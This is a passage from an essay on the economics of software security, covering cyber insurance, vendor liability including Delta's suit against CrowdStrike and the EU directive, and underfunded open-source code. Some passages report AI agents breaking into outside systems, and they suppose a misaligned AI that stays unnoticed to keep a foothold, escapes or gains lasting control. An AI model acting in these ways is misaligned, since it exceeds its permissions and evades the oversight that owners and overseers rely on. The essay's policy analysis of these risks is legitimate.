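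Governments have had similar trouble with certificates for software. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme set up by NATO governments, vendors usually pay a commercial laboratory to evaluate their product. Anderson and Moore report that vendors look for the most lenient laboratory, and that national agencies hesitate to revoke a laboratory's licence even after a scandal, for fear of discrediting the scheme. A compulsory mark such as the EU's CE marking prevents careful vendors from opting out, but it still depends on who does the checking.

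### How an insurer could reward security

An insurer has a direct interest in judging security well because it loses money when it misjudges it. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance each year of a break-in costing $1 million. An insurer would charge $100,000 plus an amount to cover its own costs and profit. If stronger login checks would lower the chance to 4%, the insurer could cut the premium by $60,000. If the checks cost $30,000 a year, the firm would save money from the first year. An insurer with thousands of clients can also learn which measures work far sooner than a firm that suffers one break-in a decade.

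But the premium reflects only what the insurer expects to pay. If the same break-in would cost patients another $3 million, and the law does not make the firm compensate them, the premium won't include those losses. Insurance can therefore help a firm reach its private optimum, but not the social optimum unless the law makes the firm liable for other people's losses. Insurance can even weaken security, since a firm that knows the insurer will pay may become careless in ways the insurer can't see.

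Insurers also have difficulty covering losses that arrive together. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, expects ten claims a year. If the break-ins are unrelated, it will very rarely see more than twenty. But if all 1,000 clients run the same program, and the 1% is the chance that an attacker uses one flaw to hit them all, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year but would owe $1 billion in the year of an attack. It must either hold enough idle capital to survive that year, which makes the insurance expensive, or refuse to cover such attacks.

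Computer security has many such risks, because so many firms use the same software. Anderson and Moore doubt that Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made it pay for the damage its flaws cause. Many firms also depend on the same cloud providers. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, notes that three providers hold more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure and each had a significant outage in 2025.

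### Cyber insurance in 2026

American cyber insurance premiums came to about $9.46 billion in 2025, up 3.5%, according to Hinton's summary of the annual report of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state regulators. This growth may be partly an artefact, since Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) attributes it to one insurer, Beazley, moving a block of business into the United States from abroad.

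Claims rose by 20%, and insurers' losses went from 48.7 cents to 53 cents for each dollar of premium. Prices still fell, and the first quarter of 2026 was the eighth in a row with cuts. If premiums were steering firms towards better security, they would be expected to rise with losses. Christopher Graham, an analyst at the rating agency AM Best quoted in Reinsurance News, contrasts this with the surge in ransomware during the pandemic, when prices went up immediately. So insurers can react quickly to losses, but at 53 cents on the dollar they may still be making enough money to compete for customers on price.

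Falling insurance prices could mean that clients have become safer, and some figures fit this. Among Chubb's clients with at least $1 billion in revenue, claims fell from about 15 per 100 policies to 10. However, the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million, so the expected loss per policy rose from about $330,000 to $440,000. For smaller clients, the average claim fell from $215,000 to $142,000.

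Most losses from cyber incidents are uninsured. Hinton puts the share of the world's economic losses from these incidents that insurance covers at about 1%, and Eurofi's *Insurance protection gaps* (2025) reports an official's estimate that possibly more than 95% are uncovered. Only 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized businesses buy cyber insurance. The number of American policies grew by a third in 2025, but mostly through small add-ons to other commercial policies. These add-ons make up 63% of policies but bring in 4% of the premium, which leaves insurers little to spend on inspecting customers' security.

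Large companies do buy proper cyber policies, but they can't insure against the worst outcomes. In Britain, cyber cover rarely exceeds £500 million, while cover for property damage and lost business can reach several billion, Rosanes reports in *Insurance products are built for silos, not the risks that matter*. Cheap policies may also cover less than they seem to. Snape (2026) warns in *Cyber's soft market is masking a coverage squeeze* of exclusions and lower limits for businesses that depend on outside technology.

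Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the think tank RAND examined insurers' regulatory filings in 2026 and found that some insurers exclude AI losses but most have not stated a position (Hinton, *RAND Read The Filings*, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters, argues that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026).

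RAND is mostly concerned with what goes wrong when businesses adopt AI, so these exclusions don't amount to a refusal to cover AI-driven attacks. An ordinary policy that covers ransomware might well cover ransomware run by an AI, unless its wording rules this out. But a break-in by an AI that no human had told to attack would be a strange case for policies written with criminals and hostile states in mind. If the policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer and the policyholder are left to argue afterwards about whether it covers the break-in.

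Insurers also lack the records to price the risk. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that most insurers are not yet set up to track AI-driven claims and file them under categories such as cyber or product liability. Firms have long made this worse by hiding incidents. Moore notes that banks hide fraud losses to avoid scaring customers away from online banking, and that infrastructure operators hide attacks to avoid drawing attention to their weaknesses.

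### The case that attacks correct the market

Buyers and insurers may matter less if losses from insecurity eventually grow large enough on their own to force improvements. The best historical evidence for this comes from the worms of the early 2000s, programs that spread between computers without human help. Healey was working at an investment bank in January 2003 when the SQL Slammer worm scanned over 90% of the internet in less than ten minutes. The bank disconnected from the internet for a week while it patched its machines, and he tallied millions of dollars in damage. He cites an estimate by Tom Johansmeyer that such worms caused more than $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars.

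The worms that hit Healey's bank all exploited software from Microsoft. The company changed its approach, taking 8,500 employees off new Windows features for two months while its security engineers retrained staff to design secure software. Healey credits this effort with reducing vulnerability across the whole system. One vendor's decision improved security for a great many customers, including those that had not demanded it. The episode is a precedent for Healey's hope that the many flaws found by AI will lead to sounder software.

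Microsoft's change was a success, and it counts against any claim that markets never correct poor security. But Healey writes that companies and policymakers together pushed Microsoft to act, so the market alone didn't correct the problem. The change was also slow to take effect. SQL Slammer and several other major worms came after Microsoft's stoppage in early 2002, because safer new products do little for the old ones that customers are still running. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the worms were impossible to miss, their victims were paying customers, and a single company could fix much of the problem. None of these conditions holds for a flaw in a hundred brands of home router.

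Individual break-ins can also be expensive enough to get a board's attention. Surnow's *Who Pays?* lists the costs of the data breach at the credit agency Equifax as $221.5 million in the short term, $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. The total is at least about $1.8 billion. Nearly nine-tenths of it came through the legal system, so Equifax would have paid far less without the lawsuits. The case supports the view that losses change behaviour, but it also suggests that the law often has to put the loss on the firm first.

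The evidence from share prices is similar. Surnow finds that small attacks cause only minor, short-lived dips, while major ones can cause significant, prolonged falls. Anderson and Moore review earlier studies, which found that a company's shares were more likely to fall if a breach exposed confidential information, and that the fall after a privacy breach tended to reverse over time. In either case, shareholders are responding to what a break-in will cost the company, so the share price reflects harm to patients or customers only if investors expect the company to pay for it.

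### What firms have spent so far

Growing danger does not seem to correct the market automatically, since security budgets did not jump in 2026. The advisory firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search survey security chiefs each year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years* reports that their surveys showed budgets growing by 8% in 2024 and 4% in 2025. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) gives 5% for 2026. About seven in ten security chiefs made AI their top priority for new spending, so firms had noticed the growing danger, but it had barely affected total budgets by September.

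Other surveys are more encouraging. Over 80% of the about 300 security leaders BCG surveyed were still increasing their budgets into 2027, though this figure doesn't show by how much. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* describes a benchmark of retail and hospitality firms in which security spending rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue during 2025. This large increase is hard to reconcile with the IANS survey, which found that retail and hospitality were among the sectors where security budgets grew most slowly that year. Differences in who answered may explain much of the discrepancy. Healthcare, where outsiders have much to lose, was also among the slowest in the IANS survey.

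The IANS survey came out before the critical flaws of October and the outages of November, so it can't show how firms responded to them. By 2 December, attacks and newly found flaws had increased demand for incident response, the work of investigating and containing break-ins, as Jones reports in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (2026). A firm may learn from a break-in and harden its systems, but spending on incident response comes after the damage. In *‘What the hell is going on?’* (2026), Geller expects businesses to struggle to upgrade old systems that weren't designed for current threats.

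The outages could also mislead a director who blames them on hurried patching into patching more slowly. There used to be a sensible case for waiting. Anderson and Moore cite research suggesting that a business did best by waiting ten to thirty days, long enough for others to discover which patches broke their systems. But attackers now move much faster. Estimates of the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack range from Healey's three hours to Surnow's day and a half, while Healey puts the average time to patch at 243 days.

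More attacks have not yet led organisations to fix a larger share of their flaws either. Verizon found that they fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of those already used in attacks, down from 38%, according to Hinton's summary of the NAIC report. Firms may be patching as hard as ever but have more to patch.

### Why ordinary crime is a poor guide to catastrophe

Firms learn best from losses that are frequent and small enough to survive. A shop that suffers card fraud every month soon finds out which precautions are worth the money. But if an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, a firm has about a 90% chance of getting through a decade without seeing it, and can't tell from those ten years whether it was safe or lucky. Comparing experiences with other firms would help if catastrophes struck one firm at a time, but a flaw in widely shared software may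 cause no harm until someone exploits it at all the firms that run the software.

Suppose a firm worth $500 million loses $2 million a year to ordinary crime. It also runs a system that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of letting an intruder cause $50 billion of damage to the country. Since the firm can't lose more than it is worth, the catastrophe costs it an expected $500,000 a year, a quarter of what crime does. The expected cost to society is $50 million a year, 25 times as much as the crime. Even if the firm learned perfectly from its own losses, it would still put most of its effort into preventing ordinary crime.

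Some precautions taken against criminals work against any intruder. A patch installed to stop a ransomware gang will also stop a misaligned AI that relies on the same flaw. Criminals may even help society by attacking first and forcing owners to make repairs. Much of the protection against a catastrophe could come about this way, without anyone planning it.

The protection will be patchy, though, because criminals seek money and usually reveal themselves when they demand it. Good backups can greatly reduce the cost of ransomware, but they don't stop an intruder from quietly using a company's computers or copying its files. Moore points out that industrial espionage is difficult to detect because the victim can still use the stolen information. An AI that wanted computing power or a foothold for later would have a similar reason to avoid causing noticeable losses, which would leave the owner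 with nothing to learn from.

Industrial control systems are perhaps the clearest example. Moore describes how electricity companies and other operators connected them to the internet because it was cheaper than running separate networks. The companies saved money immediately, while society would bear most of the cost of a major failure. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory had already shown that remote commands could destroy a large diesel generator, but few real attacks had occurred when Moore wrote in 2010. An operator judging by its past losses would have concluded that connecting its systems had saved money at no cost.

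## Who pays when insecure software causes harm

The third premise concerns the liability gap, which arises when the law does not hold the party best able to prevent a loss liable for it. If vendors had to compensate everyone harmed by flaws in their software, they would have a reason to treat those losses as their own, even without pressure from customers and insurers. *Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2012) states that the law has to place liability on those who can fix problems, and that it frequently does not.

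Some firms do face legal consequences for poor security, as Equifax did after its data breach. But Equifax was an operator that had lost its own records about identifiable people. Companies that write software for others have mostly avoided liability, although one flaw in a popular product can harm thousands of operators at once.

### Four obstacles to a claim

Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year for a records system. A ransomware gang gets in through a flaw in the system, and the hospital loses $8 million to repairs and cancelled operations.

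The hospital's first obstacle would be its own contract. Vendors usually license software instead of selling it, and the licence limits what a customer can claim. A software contract in a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware ruled out lost profits and "consequential" damages, meaning losses that follow from a failure, such as those from the hospital's cancelled operations. With a few exceptions, it capped everything else at the fees due under the agreement. Under the same terms, if those fees were one year's payment, the hospital could recover at most $100,000, or about 1% of its loss.

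Licences can also stop customers from warning each other. The standard terms of the security company CrowdStrike (2024) forbid customers from publishing performance data about its products, which makes it harder for other buyers to judge the products.

To get around the contract, the hospital could sue for negligence under tort law, which covers harm between people whether or not they have a contract. But in most US states, the economic loss rule generally limits negligence claims to losses connected with an injury or with damage to other property, so a victim can't recover purely financial losses. A patient can sue a pump's maker if a flaw makes the pump deliver too much of a drug, but the hospital usually can't sue for negligence if a flaw shuts down its billing for a month.

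Courts have two main reasons for this rule. The first is that businesses can divide financial risks by contract. The second is that, without a limit, one mistake could lead to a huge number of claims. If a bridge were damaged, for example, every nearby shop could sue for a week's lost sales. The first reason is weak when the victims are the hospital's patients, who never saw the licence.

The hospital would also have to prove causation. Attackers often delete the logs that show how they got in. Suppose the gang could have used a flaw in the records system, a flaw in another vendor's product or a stolen password, and all three are equally likely. A court normally asks whether the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the loss. Each vendor's flaw has only a one-in-three chance of being the cause, so neither vendor pays. The records system's vendor can also argue that the hospital made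 its losses worse by not keeping backups.

Finally, the vendor can blame the criminal. Courts sometimes hold that a deliberate crime breaks the causal link between one party's carelessness and another's loss, but a landlord who ignores a broken lock may still be liable for a foreseeable burglary. Attacks on software are very foreseeable, so this may be the weakest of the four obstacles in principle, but the hospital still has to pay lawyers to argue the point.

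If the hospital had to overcome all four obstacles and had an even chance at each, its chance of winning would be about 6%. Its $8 million claim would then be worth about $500,000 before legal fees. Lawyers told TechTarget that proving gross negligence, an extreme form of carelessness, can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, so most hospitals would sensibly give up.

### Delta against CrowdStrike

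On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at more than $500 million. Delta has an easier legal case than most victims of insecure software would, because no crime came between CrowdStrike's mistake and Delta's losses. Delta also knew which update had caused the crash and could afford good lawyers.

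Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. CrowdStrike filed its own suit to hold Delta to their contract, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ASIS notes that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap the kind of damages Delta sought.

In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). According to her summary, quoted by Gizmodo, Delta's central allegation is that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. She also allowed a computer trespass claim, because Delta alleges that it had chosen not to receive automatic updates. But she dismissed a fraud claim and found Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule unpersuasive (CRN, *5 Things To Watch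 In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap damages on the remaining claims in the "single-digit-millions of dollars". At $5 million, Delta would recover 1% of its loss, much like the hospital. Delta might avoid the cap if it proves its allegation of gross negligence, which courts in many states won't let a contract excuse. But CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's long recovery on its outdated systems and refusal of help, so even a court that found CrowdStrike at fault might not hold it responsible for all five days.

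In June 2026, CrowdStrike reported that the Delta case was still in discovery, when each side obtains evidence from the other. Nearly two years after the outage, no court had decided whether CrowdStrike owed Delta anything.

CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, lists about $178 million in expenses from the outage over two financial years, after insurance, and the next quarter added $18 million. That should be enough to make a vendor test its updates more carefully. But the company described its settlement offers to customers as immaterial, and its insurance covers them entirely.

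Airline passengers' losses from the CrowdStrike outage are a clear example of an externality. The passengers have recovered nothing from the company so far. They sued in Texas over costs such as new flights and hotel rooms. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that the judge had dismissed the case under the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that overrides state-law claims related to airline services. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in May with a one-word opinion, "Affirmed". Chiem (2026), in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, reports that the passengers then asked the full court to reconsider.

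Some victims may get their money back without winning in court. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* describes how United Airlines' insurer refuses to pay because, it argues, third parties have already fully compensated the airline, a claim the insurer has a financial interest in making.

### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

A legislature that wanted vendors to bear more of these losses could choose among several rules. Under a negligence rule, a vendor pays if it took less care than a reasonable vendor would have. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm caused by flaws in its software, however careful it was. A safe harbour protects a vendor from claims if it met a published standard.

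The firm in the earlier worked example shows how these rules affect spending. Suppose the firm sells software whose flaws cost other people $3 for every $1 they cost the firm. With no liability, it spends $90,000 on security, although $190,000 would be best for society as a whole. For simplicity, assume that all victims can sue successfully at no cost, and that a court applying negligence would expect the firm to spend $190,000.

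| Rule | Vendor's security spending | Vendor's total expected cost | Expected loss left with others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No liability | $90,000 | $190,000 | $300,000 |
| Negligence | $190,000 | $240,000 | $150,000 |
| Strict liability | $190,000 | $390,000 | $0 |
| Safe harbour with a $60,000 standard | $90,000 | $190,000 | $300,000 |

Negligence and strict liability both lead the vendor to spend $190,000 on security here. Under negligence, a vendor that spent slightly less would have to compensate its victims, which would raise its total cost to about $390,000. The weak safe harbour doesn't increase spending, because the vendor already spends more than the standard requires out of self-interest. A safe harbour with its standard set at $190,000 would work as well as negligence.

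The rules differ more in what they encourage vendors to spend money on. Under negligence, vendors would spend on precautions that a court can check afterwards, such as code reviews, tests and releasing an update to a few machines first. They would have less reason to drop a risky feature or rewrite old code in a safer programming language if other reasonable vendors don't. Strict liability rewards any measure that prevents harm, including those no judge would think to ask about. A safe harbour leads vendors to spend on whatever the standard lists and on auditors to confirm that they comply. That can be good value if the list is sound, but vendors will follow even an outdated list because it protects them from claims.

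Strict liability can make software users careless. If the vendor pays for every loss, a hospital has less reason to install patches promptly, so strict liability laws usually reduce compensation when the victim was partly at fault.

Many victims never sue, which weakens every rule except a safe harbour that regulators enforce themselves. If the vendor had to pay for only a tenth of outsiders' losses under strict liability, it would spend about $104,000 on security, much closer to the original $90,000 than to $190,000. Making it easier for victims to sue may therefore matter more than the choice between negligence and strict liability.

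Another limit of liability is that it makes an attack more expensive for a firm without helping the firm find its weaknesses. Moore and Anderson describe a model in which a firm that doesn't know its weakest point may reasonably wait for an attack to reveal it. They conclude that this uncertainty can explain underinvestment as well as externalities can.

### Firms too small to pay for the harm they cause

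In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that liability gives a firm too little incentive to prevent harm if the firm could cause more harm than it can pay for. Such a firm is "judgment-proof" because a court can't make it pay more than it has.

Suppose a firm worth $50 million makes remote-access software for water companies. Each year there is a 1% chance of a break-in through its product that causes $5 billion of harm. A safer design would cut that chance to 0.5%, saving society an expected $25 million a year. But the firm would go bankrupt after paying $50 million, so the safer design would save it only 0.5% of that, or $250,000 a year. If the design costs $400,000 a year, the firm has no financial reason to adopt it, even under strict liability.

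Negligence works better in this case. If courts regard the safer design as reasonable care, a firm that adopts it owes nothing if a break-in still happens. Without the design, the firm expects to lose 1% of $50 million, or $500,000 a year, so it has reason to pay $400,000 for the design. But if the design cost $600,000, the firm would reject it under either rule, even though it would save society about forty times that much.

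Governments can reduce the problem by requiring firms to hold more capital or buy insurance. If the firm had to carry $1 billion of cover, the safer design could lower its premium by about $5 million a year, provided the insurer noticed it, but cyber policies of that size are hard to find. Governments can also require the safer design in advance, which doesn't depend on the firm being able to pay for a disaster.

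CrowdStrike and Microsoft are rich enough for ordinary lawsuits to matter to them. The judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant can't pay the damages it owes, is most serious for small suppliers to critical infrastructure and for harms too large for any company to pay for.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union has moved closer to strict liability for software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

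The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a device, as a download or through the cloud. Missing security updates can make a product defective. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

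The directive also lowers the three obstacles that the hospital faced besides the economic loss rule. Manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person. Courts can order them to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a product doesn't meet mandatory safety requirements, including safety-related rules under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law backed by fines. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes by blaming the hacker who exploited the flaw, though a victim who carelessly failed to install an update may receive less.

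The directive's main limits are on who can claim and for what. Only natural persons are entitled to compensation, although their heirs or insurers can take over a claim. They can recover for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes the defective product itself, property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial losses and breaches of privacy on their own, though other national laws still apply to those losses.

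Delta would therefore recover nothing under the directive, and neither would a passenger whose only loss was a hotel bill. A patient injured because an attacker disabled an insecure medical device could have a strong claim. So could a family if an intruder exploited an unpatched home storage device and destroyed their photos. The directive should encourage makers of such products to keep issuing updates. It would do much less about an attack like Mirai, in which most of the damage was lost business for other companies.

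The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's component into a commercial product and the component is defective, the manufacturer is liable, not the volunteer. A volunteer's project can lose the exemption if it charges for the software, or if it collects personal data in return for the software and uses that data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

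Products on the market before the deadline stay under the 1985 rules. Much of the old software that most needs hardening is therefore unaffected.

### The American proposal of 2023

In March 2023, the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed shifting liability to companies that fail to take reasonable precautions with their software. The administration wanted Congress to stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and to set higher standards of care for high-risk uses. Vendors that followed secure development practices would get a safe harbour. The administration also said open-source developers should not be responsible for components that others build into commercial products.

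The proposal revived an argument that the Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024) traces back decades. The only step on liability in the administration's plan for carrying out the strategy was a legal symposium to explore possible frameworks, and Congress passed no liability law before the administration left office in January 2025. American vendors can still use their contracts to disclaim most of their liability.

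### Liability for AI developers and operators

American politicians took up liability again in the autumn of 2026, this time for AI companies, which had disclosed several cases of their models breaking into outside systems, including government websites. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a plan by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

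Developers could avoid liability more easily under a recklessness standard than under strict liability. A company that took the same precautions as its competitors might not be found reckless, even if those precautions were inadequate. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's hearing that courts could already use state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a test written for human defendants.

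In the House, Democrat Lori Trahan drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties have the most difficulty under existing law because they have no contract with the developer. Both measures were still proposals in October.

The Trump administration favours liability but not new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, think existing liability laws would work better. Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, his AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences.

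Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough. Few precedents settle who pays when a rogue agent causes damage, or how careful its developer has to be. Responsibility is also hard to divide, because an agent's developer and the company that deploys it both shape its behaviour. Relying on existing law would leave these questions to court cases that could take as long as Delta's.

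### Safer models or harder targets

Making AI companies liable would give them a reason to prevent their agents from breaking into other people's systems. They could improve training, monitor agents more closely or run dangerous tests without internet access. They could also pay to harden the systems their agents might attack, but they would rarely choose to.

Liability for AI companies recreates the free-rider problem among the companies themselves. Suppose one company expects to pay $100 million a year in damages for break-ins. For $5 million, it could build a tighter test environment that prevents 60% of them. For another $5 million, it could harden a shared software library, which would prevent 1% of them and benefit each of nine competitors equally. The company would build the test environment but would not pay for the library. Hardening the library would save it only $1 million, even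 though the ten companies together would save $10 million.

The owners of the target systems would have little new reason to harden them, and might do less if they expected AI companies to compensate them. The vendors of the flawed software would keep their disclaimers and could also blame the AI agent. The proposals would therefore mainly encourage safer models. These would reduce the danger, but they would not protect a county hospital from an agent that escaped anyway, or from one whose developer was beyond the reach of American courts.

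Shavell's problem is also most extreme here. Even the richest AI company could not compensate a whole society for a catastrophe, and if a misaligned AI gained lasting control, perhaps no one could sue. Fear of lawsuits can still lead companies to prevent small incidents, and some of the same precautions would help against large ones. But that fear gives companies no financial reason to spend on precautions that matter only in the worst cases.

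### Objections to making vendors liable

Making vendors pay for the harm their flaws cause would probably raise software prices, which is one objection to it. In the example above, strict liability raises the vendor's total cost by $200,000, and its customers might pay most of that. But outsiders were already losing $300,000, so society still gains $100,000. The gain disappears if lawyers and courts cost more than $100,000, which is a good reason to prefer rules that are cheap to apply.

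A second worry is that liability would make vendors release software more slowly. Some delay may be worthwhile for new features, but delaying patches could be dangerous because attackers now exploit some flaws within hours. CrowdStrike's faulty release was a security update, and a vendor that fears lawsuits over bad updates may hold back good ones. The EU's approach partly addresses this by making manufacturers responsible for missing updates as well as harmful ones. Some useful checks may also take very little time, since Delta alleges that testing the update on one computer would have caught the fault.

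Liability would be harder for small firms to bear than for large ones. A $200,000 audit is trivial for Microsoft but could bankrupt a company with five employees, and fewer small vendors would mean less competition. Lawmakers could write a simpler safe harbour for small firms. The EU directive lets a small software maker agree with the manufacturer using its component that the manufacturer won't seek to recover compensation from it. However, exempting small firms altogether would leave out some of the least secure suppliers, and a flaw in the software that runs a water company's pumps is just as dangerous if a small firm wrote it.

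Volunteers might stop sharing code if they could be held personally liable for a mistake in it. The 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy and the EU Product Liability Directive instead place responsibility on the company that builds the code into a product. That company can charge for the product and test the code it uses. If it finds a flaw, it might pay the volunteers to fix it for everyone, or it might fix only its own copy, since it is liable only for its own product.

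## Shared open-source code that few pay to maintain

Making the company that sells a finished product liable protects volunteers from lawsuits but doesn't pay them. The fourth premise is that much shared code has no paying owner, so its security depends on whatever time and money people give. According to *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026), almost half of the most important open-source projects have only one or two people looking after them, for little pay.

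Economists call something a public good if its supplier can't stop anyone from using it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Street lighting is a common example. Open-source code fits the definition closely, because its licence lets anyone copy it and extra copies cost its authors nothing.

The people and machines behind the code have limited capacity. When a maintainer spends an hour on one user's problem, that hour isn't available to other users. Registries, the sites from which developers download components, have to pay for computers and network traffic. In September 2025, organisations that run this infrastructure published an open letter, *Open infrastructure is not free*, which had eight signatories according to IT Brew's *Stewards of public open source infrastructure say it's time to change* (2025). The signatories complained that most large-scale users consume the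 services unsustainably and that most of these systems "rely on goodwill rather than mechanisms that align responsibility with usage". A registry could at least charge its heaviest users, since it can cut them off, but developers gave up that option for their code when they chose an open-source licence.

### Why companies that need the code still wait

Small users don't pay for shared code because each gains too little from it. It is less obvious why a large company would wait when a flaw could cost it more than the repair.

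Suppose a flaw in a free library would cost each of several web-hosting companies $2 million, and repairing it would cost $500,000. Any one of them would save money by paying for the whole repair, but each would save more if another company paid. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma.

If the companies are alike and decide separately, each may wait in the hope that another will pay for the repair. In equilibrium, paying and waiting are equally attractive, which happens when the chance that none of the others pays equals the cost of the repair divided by the loss it prevents, here 25%. Adding more companies then makes the repair less likely, even if each could easily afford it. With two companies, each waits with a probability of 25%, and there is a 6% chance that both wait and the flaw stays. With ten, each waits with a probability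 of about 86%, and the chance that nobody pays rises to 21%.

Real companies can talk to each other, for example through a foundation that collects money for a project. The model also has a stable outcome in which one company always pays and the others know it, but this works only until that company loses interest.

Companies do contribute to open source for selfish reasons. A company that fixes a bug only in its own copy has to redo the fix with every new release, so it saves work by giving the fix to the project. Companies also pay developers to add features they want. Employees of technology companies write most of the changes to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, so the fourth premise is false for some shared code.

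These motives are weaker for security. A missing feature or a bug that crashes a company's website has a known cost. A security review may find nothing, and if it does find a flaw, the company doesn't see the attack that fixing it prevents.

Many companies don't seem to check whether anybody maintains the code they use. LeadDev describes a 2026 audit by the security company Black Duck, which found that 93% of 947 commercial codebases contained components that nobody had worked on for two years. Black Duck sells tools for managing this problem, and some small components need no further work. But only 7% of the components were the latest version, and 41% were at least ten versions behind, so the users of those older versions had not installed even the free improvements.

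### What the code is worth

*The Value of Open Source Software*, by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou (2024), contains the best-known estimate of what open-source code is worth. They used data on the open-source packages in companies' products and those that public websites run. For each package, they counted the lines of code, converted them into months of work with a standard model of programming costs, and multiplied the result by programmers' wages.

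"The Value of Open Source Software" estimates that rewriting widely used open-source packages once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a package had to write its own version, the total would be about $8.8 trillion, roughly 2,100 times as much. The paper also found that 5% of the developers created 96% of the value measured by the larger figure.

The larger figure, $8.8 trillion, is based on the assumption that without open source, each company would write its own version of software such as a web server. More realistically, a few vendors would write it and sell it to the rest, for much less in total. But even if the figure were a hundred times too high, users would be getting $88 billion of value from code that cost about $4 billion to write.

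That gap doesn't show that society spends too little on maintenance, because the code already exists and most of its value would remain next year if nobody touched it. The fourth premise depends on what another dollar of upkeep would achieve, which is easier to judge project by project.

### What PHP costs and who pays for it

About 70% of all websites run on PHP, a programming language for interactive sites. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) lists Facebook, WordPress, Wikipedia and Etsy among the sites that use it or started out on it. Quintin, who works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, writes that PHP depends on a small number of volunteers working in their free time. That is only partly true now, because a foundation has been paying some of PHP's developers since 2021.

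The PHP Foundation began after Nikita Popov, who had worked on PHP for ten years, decided to move on. How-To Geek's *What the new PHP Foundation means for PHP's future* notes that nobody was ready to take over from him. JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, helped to set up the foundation and promised it $100,000 a year. FOSS Force (2021) reports that the founders expected about $300,000 a year in total.

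They have raised much more than that. The table uses the accounts in the PHP Foundation's *Impact and Transparency Report 2025*. The last column is the total the foundation had received, after fees, but not yet spent.

| Period | Contributions | Left after fees | Spending | Unspent since 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021–22 | $712,484 | $622,211 | $133,285 | $488,926 |
| 2023 | $478,767 | $418,669 | $275,181 | $632,414 |
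| 2024 | $683,550 | $600,440 | $635,487 | $597,367 |
| 2025 | $730,534 | $645,191 | $784,376 | $458,182 |

In 2025 the foundation deliberately spent about $139,000 more than it received after fees, to keep its developers while it looked for more sponsors. It described its reserves as healthy, and they would cover deficits of that size for about three more years. The number of sponsors and individual donors fell substantially that year, to 536, but their total giving rose.

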